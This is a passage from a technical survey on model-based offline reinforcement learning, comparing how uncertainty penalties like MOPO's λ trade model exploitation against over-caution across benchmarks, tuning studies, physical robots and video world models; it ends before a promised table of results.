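| The policy's actions compared with the recorded ones | often very different | often very different | very similar | no |
| Real return after lowering λ | falls or stays poor | falls or stays poor | rises | yes |

Suppose the walking robot never earns more than 5 per step and γ is 0.99, so no discounted return can exceed 500. If the Q-values and the model's return are both around 400 but the real return is 60, the policy is exploiting the model. If the Q-values are around 40,000, the bootstrapped values have diverged. If the Q-values are around 120, the real return is 180, and halving λ raises it to 240, the penalty was too strong.

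Low Q-values alone don't prove over-conservatism, because MOPO's guarantee relies on the penalised return being lower than the real one. A policy that stays close to the data doesn't prove it either, since that is the right behaviour if an expert collected the data. Only the test in the last row shows that less caution would help, and it can mislead when rollouts are short, because the penalty may also be holding down the Q-values at edge-of-reach states. It is safer to deal with those values before lowering λ.

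Only testing in the real environment can show conclusively that a method is too cautious. In the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues, every offline sign is the same whether the untried arm is good or bad.

A partial substitute is to compare the Q-values at the start of an episode with the returns in the dataset, as *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) does. A value far below the recorded returns is suspicious, because the agent could have earned those returns by imitation. But that study treats the closest match as the best result, which penalises a policy that is better than the recorded one.

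### Tuning against the real environment

Most published methods avoid the problem by testing policies in the simulator that produced the data. The settings for MOPO, RAMBO and ROMI were all chosen separately for each dataset by comparing final scores. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) argues that such results can be too optimistic for purely offline use, and instead uses one configuration for each family of tasks.

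Lu and colleagues showed in 2021 how much these choices matter. They searched for better MOPO settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of the settings tried so far to decide what to try next. The search covered the choice of uncertainty measure, the value of λ, the rollout length (up to 50 steps) and the number of models (up to 15). It took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset. The table compares some of the results with their own run of MOPO with hand-tuned settings.

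| Dataset | Uncertainty measure found | λ found | Rollout length found | Hand-tuned score | Score after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | Ensemble variance | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Hopper medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | Maximum predicted variance | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
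| Walker2d medium-replay | Ensemble standard deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
| Average of all twelve | | | | 34.2 | 65.2 |

Half of the settings found by the search used rollouts of at least 37 steps, compared with MOPO's usual one or five. On two Hopper datasets, the search combined long rollouts with weights near 40, so it did not simply reduce the caution. The longer rollouts probably also helped keep the Q-values under control, though the experiment did not measure this.

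Tuning alone nearly doubled MOPO's score and brought it level with MOReL and COMBO, which had seemed much better, with averages of 64.4 and 64.1 in their own papers. Although MOReL's figure comes from a newer version of the data with better Hopper trajectories, the comparison still shows that a 30-point difference between two methods may come entirely from their settings.

### An automatic rule for λ

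Lu and colleagues also tried a rule that adjusts λ during training, without any test in the real environment. The user chooses a target Λ, and the rule changes λ to minimise

$$J(\lambda)=\mathbb E\big[\log\lambda\,\big(\Lambda-\lambda\,u(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where u is the estimated uncertainty. The intended procedure appears to be as follows.

1. Start with λ = 1.
2. In each round of training, compute the average penalty λu over a batch of states and actions.
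3. Raise λ if the average is below Λ, and lower it if the average is above.
4. Repeat until the average penalty is close to Λ. In the experiments, λ tended to settle within 50 rounds.

The formula as printed does the opposite in step 3. If we hold the bracket fixed, the slope of J with respect to log λ is Λ − λu, so minimising J lowers λ when the penalty is already below its target. Since λ did settle, the code probably uses the opposite sign.

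λ ends up roughly equal to Λ divided by the average uncertainty. With Λ = 1 and an average uncertainty of 0.2, λ becomes 5. If another measure gives values twice as large for the same states, λ becomes 2.5 and the average penalty stays the same. λ therefore doesn't have to be retuned by hand when the uncertainty measure or ensemble size changes.

The rule fixes how much caution the agent applies on average, but the user still has to choose that amount, and its effect still depends on the size of the rewards. An average penalty of 1 per step reduces the reward of a HalfCheetah expert that earns about 12 per step by 8%, and that of a Hopper that earns 2.4 per step by 42%. The rule also doesn't ensure that the penalty matches the model's real errors.

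With Λ = 1, 20-step rollouts and the ensemble standard deviation on every dataset, the average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for hand-tuned MOPO. The gain can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the rollout length and the uncertainty measure also changed. A second setup used Λ = 0.5 and 10-step rollouts. Choosing the better of the two setups for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but that choice again requires real returns.

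### Counting the tests

Someone who can run a few real episodes can test for over-caution directly by training policies with several values of λ and running each one. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that researchers should count these tests. They distinguish deploying a single policy untested, choosing among several policies before deployment, choosing among them after deployment, and continuing to train on new data. Many researchers present their results as plain offline learning although they chose among policies after an unstated number of tests.

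To fix this, they define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting, and the ranges must stay the same across datasets. They draw settings at random from these ranges, train 20 policies and record each policy's returns over many episodes. They then simulate a practitioner who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. An upper-confidence-bound rule picks the next policy to test by adding a bonus to each policy's average return so far and choosing the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a policy is tested more. After each test, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the result against the number of tests.

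None of the ten algorithms did best on all nine datasets. On every task other than walking and running, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower and never beat simple imitation of the recorded actions, however many tests the practitioner could run. Their original papers had evaluated them mainly on simulated robots like those in the walking tasks, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that the methods were overfitted to those robots.

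Some of the weakness came from how these methods train the policy. The researchers kept MOPO's dynamics models but trained the policy with ReBRAC, a model-free algorithm that keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. The combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. So a poor score for a model-based method doesn't by itself show that the penalty was wrong.

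Testing more policies sometimes made the choice worse. On Hopper medium, some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Suppose one policy always returns 90, while three others each return 100 or 40 with equal probability, for an average of 70. If the steady policy and one erratic policy are each tested once, the erratic one looks better half the time. If all four are tested once, an erratic policy looks best 87.5% of the time. Only repeated tests of the same policies correct this, so a practitioner comparing values of λ shouldn't trust a single good episode.

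In these evaluations, as in earlier ones, the model-based methods took the rule for ending an episode from the real environment's code rather than learning it, so their simulated rollouts used the exact definition of a fall. Jackson and colleagues kept this practice for comparability but recommend that future work avoid it.

### Choosing settings from the data alone

If even a few real episodes are too risky, the practitioner needs an estimate of each policy's return. The simplest estimate comes from the policy's own Q-values. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, ranks policies by their average Q-value at the end of training. Its Q-values turned out too low, which doesn't harm the ranking if all are too low by a similar amount. But this ranking tends to favour policies trained with small penalties, which lower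 the Q-values less, and it would put first a policy whose Q-values had grown far too high.

Another way is to run each policy in the learned model. This risks a second round of the winner's curse, because the policy that exploits the model best also gets the highest estimate. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the risk by checking the ensemble before they use it to compare policies. Their check uses the posterior information loss (PIL), which measures how much the models' predictions differ from the truth. For models with a predicted standard deviation σ, it splits into

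$$\text{PIL}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\|\bar\mu-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\text{error of the average}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where y is the true mean outcome, μᵢ is one member's prediction and μ̄ is the average prediction. The formula includes rewards as well as next states.

First, they choose the networks and the ensemble so that the PIL is small and its two parts are about equal. Suppose σ is 0.1, the members' average prediction is off by 0.1, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02. The error term is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 and the disagreement term is 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02, so the members agree far more closely than their accuracy justifies. Singh found this kind of overconfidence in the model of the four-legged robot. Once the ensemble meets both conditions, they run each candidate policy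 in its members and choose the settings with the highest median return.

Fellows and colleagues prove that the PIL limits how far the policy with the highest average return across models can fall short of the best one. Let R be the largest possible difference between two returns. The shortfall is at most

$$2R\,\sqrt{1-e^{-\text{PIL}/(1-\gamma)}},$$

using the PIL of whichever policy makes it largest. With γ = 0.99, this exceeds R, and so says nothing, unless the PIL is below about 0.003. The theorem also needs the PIL on the states that policies would visit, whereas in practice the researchers measure it on held-out transitions from the dataset. If every member predicts the knee glide and no recorded transition contradicts it, the ensemble passes the check.

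#### What the estimates achieved

SOReL, the first of their two methods, applies this procedure to a Bayesian agent of the kind described in the previous section and also predicts the agent's real return. On HalfCheetah, its predictions were off by 120 on average in cases where the ensemble passed the check. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a fixed policy's Q-values from the dataset, was off by 470. On Hopper, the errors were 70 for SOReL and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. With little data, SOReL tended to predict too low a return, which is the safer error before deployment.

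Their other method, TOReL, chooses settings for existing algorithms and only needs to rank those settings correctly. The table gives the correlation between its estimates and the real returns across different settings of MOPO and MOReL. The full-replay datasets are the researchers' own, and the other three come from D4RL.

| Dataset | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah full-replay | 0.98 | 0.93 |
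| Hopper full-replay | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d full-replay | −0.68 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Hopper medium | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1.00 | −0.53 |

Nine of the twelve correlations are above 0.9, even though the method uses no real returns. The other three are useless or misleading. Where the correlation is −0.68 or −0.53, the setting that looks best is likely to be one of the worst, and the user cannot tell this from the estimates alone. Fellows and colleagues count 18 strong and statistically significant correlations across all 28 combinations of dataset and algorithm, including model-free ones.

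They also measured how many real steps Jackson and colleagues' testing procedure needs to match TOReL when tuning ReBRAC. It needed 16,000 steps (16 full episodes) on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper and 5,000 to 7,700 on two tasks with a robot hand. On Walker2d, it did not match TOReL within the budget. Running 16 episodes is easy in a simulator, but it may be unacceptable on a machine that one bad policy could break.

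For SOReL's robot tasks, the researchers deliberately collected data on poor, medium and expert behaviour, and they state that the method needs all three unless the user supplies prior knowledge about the dynamics. An industrial plant that has run under one cautious policy for years has no such data, and over-caution is also hardest to recognise in that case.

### Replacing caution with new data

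If the robot can try the longer stride a few times in the real environment, the models learn what happens, their disagreement falls, and the penalty shrinks without any change to λ.

*MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for robot arms that work from camera images. It first trains an ensemble of models and a policy offline, with a penalty on disagreement between the models and a term that encourages the policy to imitate successful recorded trajectories. The robot then acts in the real environment, and after each episode MOTO adds the new data and updates the models and the policy.

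In one test, a simulated arm has to operate four objects in a kitchen, such as a microwave and a light switch. The "mixed" dataset contains a few complete successes, while the "partial" dataset has no episode in which the arm operates all four objects. After offline training on the partial data, the policy reached an average reward of 3.52 out of 4 inside the model, although no recorded episode exceeded 3. The researchers concluded that the offline data weren't enough to learn the dynamics adequately. After online training, MOTO succeeded in 100% of attempts on the mixed task and 90.5% on the partial one. DreamerV2, an earlier model-based method without the penalty or the imitation term, reached 77.5% on the mixed task and 13.5% on the partial one.

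The online phase lasted 500,000 steps, about four times the size of the offline dataset, so the experiment isn't evidence that a few trials are enough. It did test MOPO's guarantee relative to the best policy. As training continued on the partial task, the gap to an expert stayed within a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement along the expert's actions, consistent with the guarantee. But the researchers left that multiple free, so the test supports the relationship and not any particular λ.

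Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a penalty can stop the robot from exploring a behaviour, in which case the new data never include it. But without the penalty and the imitation term, policies learned to hit the light switch with the robot's head.

Two other approaches prepare for the online phase instead of changing how the agent learns in it. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a learned model only to choose settings for an agent that will learn in the real environment. The model's predicted returns can be wrong as long as the settings that score best in the model are also best in the real environment. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains many policies offline with different algorithms and settings, predicts how much each would improve with further training, and continues with the most promising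 one, switching if another policy becomes more promising. The candidates can include both cautious and bolder policies, so nobody has to fix the degree of caution beforehand.

### Repairing the model from human judgements

People can often see that a simulated movement is impossible even if they couldn't perform the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to correct the dynamics model. A person looks at two simulated transitions and picks the more realistic one. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to transition A. The model's implied probability that the person picks A over B is

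$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(A)-\ell(B))}},$$

and training adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices more probable. Suppose ℓ is −1 for the knee glide and −3 for a fall from the same posture. The formula then gives a 12% chance that the person finds the fall more realistic. If the person does pick the fall, training makes the fall more likely in the model and the glide less likely.

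Human raters must be asked which behaviour is more realistic, not which is more successful. A rater asked which of two robots solves a maze better might choose one that walks through a wall, and training a reward model on that answer would reinforce exploitation of the learned model's errors.

Comparisons carry little information, so a model learned from them alone needed around a million labels to reach an error similar to that of a model learned from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained ensemble and collects comparisons mostly for states where the ensemble's members disagree. The table shows the percentage of transitions that models of simple mazes predicted correctly, before and after 1,600 labels.

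| Maze size | Before | Questions chosen uniformly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Uniformly chosen questions can also make the model less accurate. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels from such questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

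The labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics. Real people would make mistakes, and they would struggle to spot errors that look plausible, such as a block sliding slightly too far on a slippery table. Because RENEW simulates random actions and selects for disagreement between ensemble members, it may never show people the knee glide if all the members predict it. Showing people the trained policy's own rollouts would catch that error more reliably. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' accuracy, not the returns of policies trained in them, so the experiments don't show how much less caution a repaired model would need.

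## What comparisons show about the trade-off

Published comparisons are usually between complete methods, so the degree of caution changes along with the dynamics models, the rollout length and the learning algorithm. Ni and colleagues avoided this problem with their method, NEUBAY, which averages over 100 dynamics models and does not penalize uncertainty. They added an uncertainty penalty and varied its weight, keeping all other settings fixed.

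### NEUBAY with a penalty

With the penalty, the simulated reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{u(s,a)}{\bar u},$$

where u is the ensemble disagreement and ū is its average over the dataset. A step of average uncertainty therefore loses λ, whatever the dataset. The table gives average normalised scores. The last two rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scores about zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
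|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, three robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL, a penalty weight of up to 0.2 hardly changes the average score, a weight of 1 lowers it by 7 points and a weight of 5 lowers it by 23. On NeoRL, every increase lowers the average. On Adroit, the score falls, rises and falls again as the weight increases, which is not surprising with only three datasets. On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty removes most of the score.

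NEUBAY's long rollouts already keep the Q-values at edge-of-reach states under control, so the penalty isn't needed for that. The sweep therefore comes closer than earlier experiments to measuring how much a penalty helps against the model's own errors, and on these benchmarks it helps very little on average.

NEUBAY still has some caution built in at λ = 0, because its rollouts stop when the disagreement exceeds the largest value in the dataset. The penalty therefore acts mostly on steps that are no more uncertain than the most uncertain recorded step. A method without that cut-off might need the penalty more. NEUBAY also relies heavily on recorded transitions. Earlier model-based methods commonly gave them 5% of the weight in training, while NEUBAY's best setting was 50% or 80% on 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets. Ni and colleagues describe this heavier weighting as a softer form of regularisation.

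The sweep also favours λ = 0, because the researchers tuned the weight given to real data and one of the learning rates without a penalty, and kept those values for the other columns. A cautious version with its own tuned settings would probably do somewhat better than it does in the table.

### What the averages hide

On Hopper medium, the score rises from 54.2 without a penalty to 105.8 at λ = 0.2, then falls to 74.0 and 64.8 at larger values of λ. This dataset accounts for the apparent tie on D4RL between no penalty and λ = 0.2. The average of the other eleven datasets falls from 82.5 without a penalty to 78.1 at λ = 0.2.

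Neither the robot nor the type of data is enough to predict the right penalty weight. Walker2d medium contains the same kind of data as Hopper medium, but its score falls from 106.4 to 77.9 at the weight that helps Hopper most. On NeoRL, by contrast, all three Hopper datasets do best without a penalty, while Walker2d improves with one, from 43.9 to 53.2 on the low-quality data and from 62.7 to 72.2 on the high-quality data.

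Picking the best of the five weights for each D4RL dataset would give an average score of 86.8, higher than any published method in Ni and colleagues' comparison. That figure is too optimistic, because picking the highest scores favors weights that did well by chance. Nearly all of the gain comes from Hopper medium and Hopper random. On Hopper random, a small penalty raises the average from 24.5 to 48.2, but the scores without a penalty have a standard deviation of 28.5 across six training runs, so the gain may be noise. The gain on Hopper medium is much too large to be noise between runs, since the standard deviation there is 7.2.

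Grouping the datasets by quality and coverage gives a clearer pattern. Ni and colleagues count random data and NeoRL's low sets as low quality. Medium-replay and medium-expert data have moderate coverage because they combine data from policies of different skill. D4RL's medium data and NeoRL's medium and high data have narrow coverage. The next table averages their scores within these groups, including the three Adroit datasets but not AntMaze.

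| Type of data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality (7 datasets) | 33.9 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage (7) | 102.6 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 93.2 | 76.4 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage (10) | 71.5 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 52.6 |

A weight of 1 lowers the score by 23% on low-quality data, 9% with moderate coverage and 5% with narrow coverage, as one would expect from the two-armed slot machine. Ni and colleagues also count one AntMaze dataset as low quality, which brings the total to eight, and find that strong penalties clearly hurt on six of them. At λ = 5, HalfCheetah's score on random data drops from 37.0 to 1.2 and Walker2d's from 34.1 to 0.0, so the trained policies are no better than the random one that collected the data.

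The collapse on AntMaze probably has a different cause. The robot there loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, it loses a discounted total of 100 if it never arrives and 95 if it arrives after 300 steps. An extra penalty of about 0.05 per step along the way would cancel the advantage of arriving, if standing still in a familiar corner carries almost no penalty. Even λ = 0.04 comes close to that. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it shows why a weight that is negligible for a running robot can be too large in a task with a distant goal.

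### Rankings of whole methods

Ni and colleagues also compare NEUBAY's scores with those in other papers. In the table, LEQ is a conservative model-based method by Park and Lee, and the ROMI average for D4RL comes from the total in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. The Adroit and AntMaze columns now include every dataset the researchers used, so NEUBAY's averages are lower than in the sweep.

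| Method | D4RL, three robots | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 70.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | – |
| COMBO | 66.8 | 49.0 | – | 22.9 |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | – | – | 11.2 |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 | 23.0 | 31.1 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 60.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 or 28.9 |
| LEQ | 76.9 | 63.6 | – | 64.9 |
| VIPO | 83.6 | 73.3 | – | – |
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

The best conservative method beats NEUBAY on every benchmark, by 3.5 points on D4RL, 8.6 on NeoRL and 36 on AntMaze. On Adroit, the best model-based method, MoMo, averages 28.1, and the model-free ReBRAC averages 35.2.

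Small differences in this table mean little because the methods were tuned and trained differently. MOBILE has two AntMaze scores because two papers used different settings, and in one of them it scored zero. MOBILE's developers retuned MOPO to get its score of 70.3, more than twice the 34.2 that Lu and colleagues got with hand-tuned settings. Training ranged from 1 million policy updates for LEQ and ROMI to 2 million for NEUBAY and 3 million for VIPO. So neither NEUBAY's tie with MOBILE on D4RL nor VIPO's lead of 3.5 points shows whether penalties are needed.

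The gap on AntMaze is too large to dismiss this way. On the two largest mazes, LEQ scores about 60 and NEUBAY about zero. LEQ is conservative, yet adding a penalty to NEUBAY made its AntMaze results far worse, so the way a method applies caution can evidently matter more than the amount.

#### Results by type of data

To find out where NEUBAY is worth using, Ni and colleagues counted the datasets on which it was among the best methods, meaning that its average was not significantly different from the highest.

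| Type of data | Among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

Methods whose scores vary a lot pass the test more easily, because their scores are harder to distinguish from better ones. On Hopper random, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 and the best method averaged 33.4. With a standard deviation of 28.5, the difference isn't significant, so the dataset counts in NEUBAY's favour. The low-quality group also includes three Adroit datasets on which NEUBAY scored zero and most other methods did little better.

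Penalising uncertainty more heavily didn't improve NEUBAY's poor average result on narrow data. In the sweep, no penalty weight did better than λ = 0 when averaged over the narrow datasets, although Hopper medium improved greatly. The pen task in Adroit suggests that when the data are narrow but good, staying near the recorded actions works far better than penalising the model's uncertainty, at least for this ensemble. Its human dataset has only about 5,000 transitions, but they are good ones, with an average score of 88.7. Imitating them gives 71.0, and ReBRAC, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, reaches 103.2. NEUBAY scores 20.8, and the best penalty weight raises this only to 35.9.

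#### Reliability and tuning

NEUBAY's runs also vary more than those of its best competitors. On Walker2d medium, it averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0, while VIPO averaged 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. If NEUBAY's scores were normally distributed, about 28% of its runs would score below VIPO's average. Someone who can train and test twenty policies would choose NEUBAY, but VIPO might be a sensible choice for someone who has to deploy the first policy they train. A penalty made MOPO's HalfCheetah runs more consistent, but Ni and colleagues' sweep reports only averages, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would do the same for NEUBAY.

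Like most published scores, these depend on tuning in the real environment. For each D4RL dataset, Ni and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of settings and reported the best. The benchmarks are therefore much better evidence of how each degree of caution can perform after good tuning than of how it performs without tuning. Performance without tuning matters more when judging caution, because a guard is most useful to people who can't check the policy before using it.

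The simulators are also easy to model. They have deterministic physics, a known rule for when a robot has fallen, and no measurement noise in the robot's reported state. Long rollouts, which NEUBAY depends on, are therefore more accurate than they would be on a machine with worn joints and noisy sensors.

### The same trade-off on physical robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested an uncertainty penalty on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. Each had to walk at a commanded velocity.

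The dynamics model is a recurrent network that takes the last 32 steps as input and predicts the next one through five separate output layers. The variance of the five mean predictions is the uncertainty u, and the policy trains on r − λu, as in MOPO. Unlike in MOPO, rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, instead of one to five. Training also differs from MOPO in using PPO, a policy-gradient method that is standard for legged robots, because algorithms built on Q-values have proved hard to stabilise on these robots.

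With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, colliding with things or not walking at all. With λ at 2 or above, the robots stood in place or made small, useless movements. Setting λ to 1 worked. Li and colleagues then took policies trained with λ at 0.2, 1 and 2, ran them on the hardware, and saw the same three outcomes.

This is the clearest physical demonstration of both failures. The usable range is narrow, since a weight that is too large is only four times one that is too small. The paper describes the hardware runs in words and videos but doesn't give a score for each weight, so we don't know how sharply performance falls on either side of that range.

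NEUBAY did well without a penalty, but it stops a rollout at high uncertainty and spreads its rollouts over 100 separate models. Li and colleagues do neither, which explains why their robots needed a penalty. Their five predictions share one recurrent network, and every rollout follows the average prediction, which Kurutach and colleagues had found did not prevent overfitting. The penalty was therefore almost the only thing keeping the policy from exploiting the model. High rewards in the model combined with failure outside it are also the sign of model exploitation, so edge-of-reach errors can't easily explain the result.

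Li and colleagues also compared penalised and unpenalised versions in simulation, on an arm that had to reach a target and on the two walking robots. The two PPO versions use the same basic model and learning algorithm. On the arm, the unpenalised version worked as long as the dataset covered enough of the task. On the walking tasks, where small errors about balance matter more, it led to falls and collisions.

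#### Mixing real and simulated data

The researchers varied the share of real transitions in the model's training data and measured how well the resulting policies walked on a real ANYmal D robot.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

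The policy that collected the real data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. So offline training with a penalty improved on the behaviour in its data. It also slightly outperformed the online policy, but that lead is less impressive because the online policy never had any real data.

Li and colleagues explain the surprising decline in the last two rows by noting that the real data contain few falls or near-falls, because the robot followed a competent policy inside a safety boundary. The simulated data contain plenty of both because they come from policies at every stage of training. A model trained on few falls may wrongly predict that a stumbling robot recovers, and if all five output layers learned from the same safe data, they may agree on that prediction. No value of λ corrects such a shared error. The last two rows also use more real data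 than the total given in the paper's appendix, about an hour or 200,000 transitions, and the reason is unclear.

#### A partial reproduction

In September 2026, Zymla and colleagues repeated the penalty experiment in simulation, training policies for an ANYmal D with several penalty weights. They had to rebuild the offline training because the released code covers only online training and includes no dataset.

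Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. As the penalty weight λ rose, the uncertainty and the reward in the model both fell, and the gap between the rewards in the model and the simulator narrowed. Zymla and colleagues conclude that this matches the original findings.

Zymla and colleagues' conclusion confirms the exploitation side of the trade-off better than the over-caution side, because it concerns only the gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and the reward it earns outside it. A robot that stands still earns the same small reward in both, so the gap can vanish while the policy becomes useless. Finding the best weight requires looking at the simulated return itself. Zymla and colleagues also found no clear difference between policies trained in their own dynamics model and policies trained in a model that had been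 trained with fixed rollouts, although their model was more accurate over long predictions.

Zymla and colleagues also tested the dynamics model that Li and colleagues had released. The new ANYmal data came from the same type of robot but a different source, and the model predicted no better than always guessing the average state. This is one more reason not to reuse a penalty weight from another paper.

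### Large video world models

Researchers increasingly train policies inside large networks that generate video of what would happen next. These networks, usually called world models, are dynamics models whose states are images or compressed images. Training a hundred of them, as NEUBAY does with its small networks, would be extremely expensive, so researchers tend to guard against model errors in other ways.

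#### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings of human play. The task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2,541 hours of play.

The agent has no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty in its training objective. Its main guard is imitation. The policy first learns to copy the human players, and a frozen copy of it then serves as a reference. During training in the world model, the objective includes a cost of

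$$0.3\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the reference. If the policy always takes an action that the reference would take half the time, the cost is 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.2. If the reference would take the action 1% of the time, the cost is 0.3 × ln 100, or 1.4. The cost is the same whether the model predicts the action's consequences well or badly, so it falls on useful discoveries as much as on exploits.

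Other choices limit the damage from model errors. Rollouts start from recorded situations. The policy update uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an absurdly high predicted return changes the policy no more than a modest one. The world model receives slightly corrupted versions of past frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. The policy learns to imitate only sequences in which a player accomplishes something relevant, but the world model learns dynamics from all the recordings. Hafner and colleagues did this to avoid optimistic predictions, since a model trained only on successes would predict more of them.

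Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning from recordings alone, succeeding in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, a necessary earlier step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the players. Training inside the world model improved on imitation most at the hardest steps, so an agent can be kept close to human behaviour and still do better than imitation alone.

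Hafner and colleagues report that the balance between the terms of the objective is highly robust, but their main ablations compare world-model designs and ways of training the agent, and don't vary the strength of the pull. Their experiment shows that one form of caution can work in a very large model, but not how much improvement that caution prevents.

#### Correcting the model with new robot data

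Several groups apply the same idea to robot arms. They start with a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and improve it inside a video world model.

Three papers from early 2026 deal with the model's errors mainly by correcting the model. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimism in world models to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. It runs the policy on the real robot, records failures as well as successes, and fine-tunes the world model on both. Its explanation fits the decline Li and colleagues saw when they added too much safe data, and Dreamer 4's use of unselected recordings. The models in an ensemble also share this over-optimism, so a penalty on their disagreement tends to miss it.

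*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) repeats the correction. As the policy learns, its behaviour moves away from the model's training data, so each improved policy produces new rollouts for retraining the model. After two rounds, success on two real-robot tasks had risen by 36.7% and 26.6%. *WoVR* (2026) updates the model in a similar way and also restricts how the policy may use it, for example by starting rollouts from selected key frames.

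These methods reduce the need for caution by collecting more data, which offline learning rules out. Someone with a fixed dataset therefore can't judge from their success how cautious to be.

#### A penalty on hallucinated video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, come closest to testing the cost of caution in a video world model. They train a separate network to estimate how unreliable a piece of generated video is. To get training examples, they have the world model generate video for recorded actions and compare it with what the camera really saw, looking at the objects' appearance, depth and motion as well as the sharpness of the image. The result is a score H between 0 and 1, and the policy's reward becomes

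$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R .$$

Here α sets the degree of caution. If H is 0.5, an apparent success keeps 85% of its reward when α is 0.3 and 50% when α is 1.

The network learns from the model's actual mistakes, so it can in principle catch errors that all members of an ensemble would make, as long as similar errors occur for recorded actions. On 50 short videos that people had labelled, it gave a hallucinated video a higher score than a sound one 94% of the time. Video that looks sharp can still be wrong about what happens, and a score based on image quality alone ranked the videos correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

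But the penalty has no effect when all the rollouts being compared have the same H, however large α is. The learning algorithm rescales the rewards in each group of rollouts by their spread, which cancels the shared factor 1 − αH. The penalty can therefore steer the policy towards more reliable rollouts only when some in the group are more reliable than others.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Spatial, Object and Goal groups of simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The version without a penalty is *WoVR* without its updates to the model. The table shows success rates after 200 training steps.

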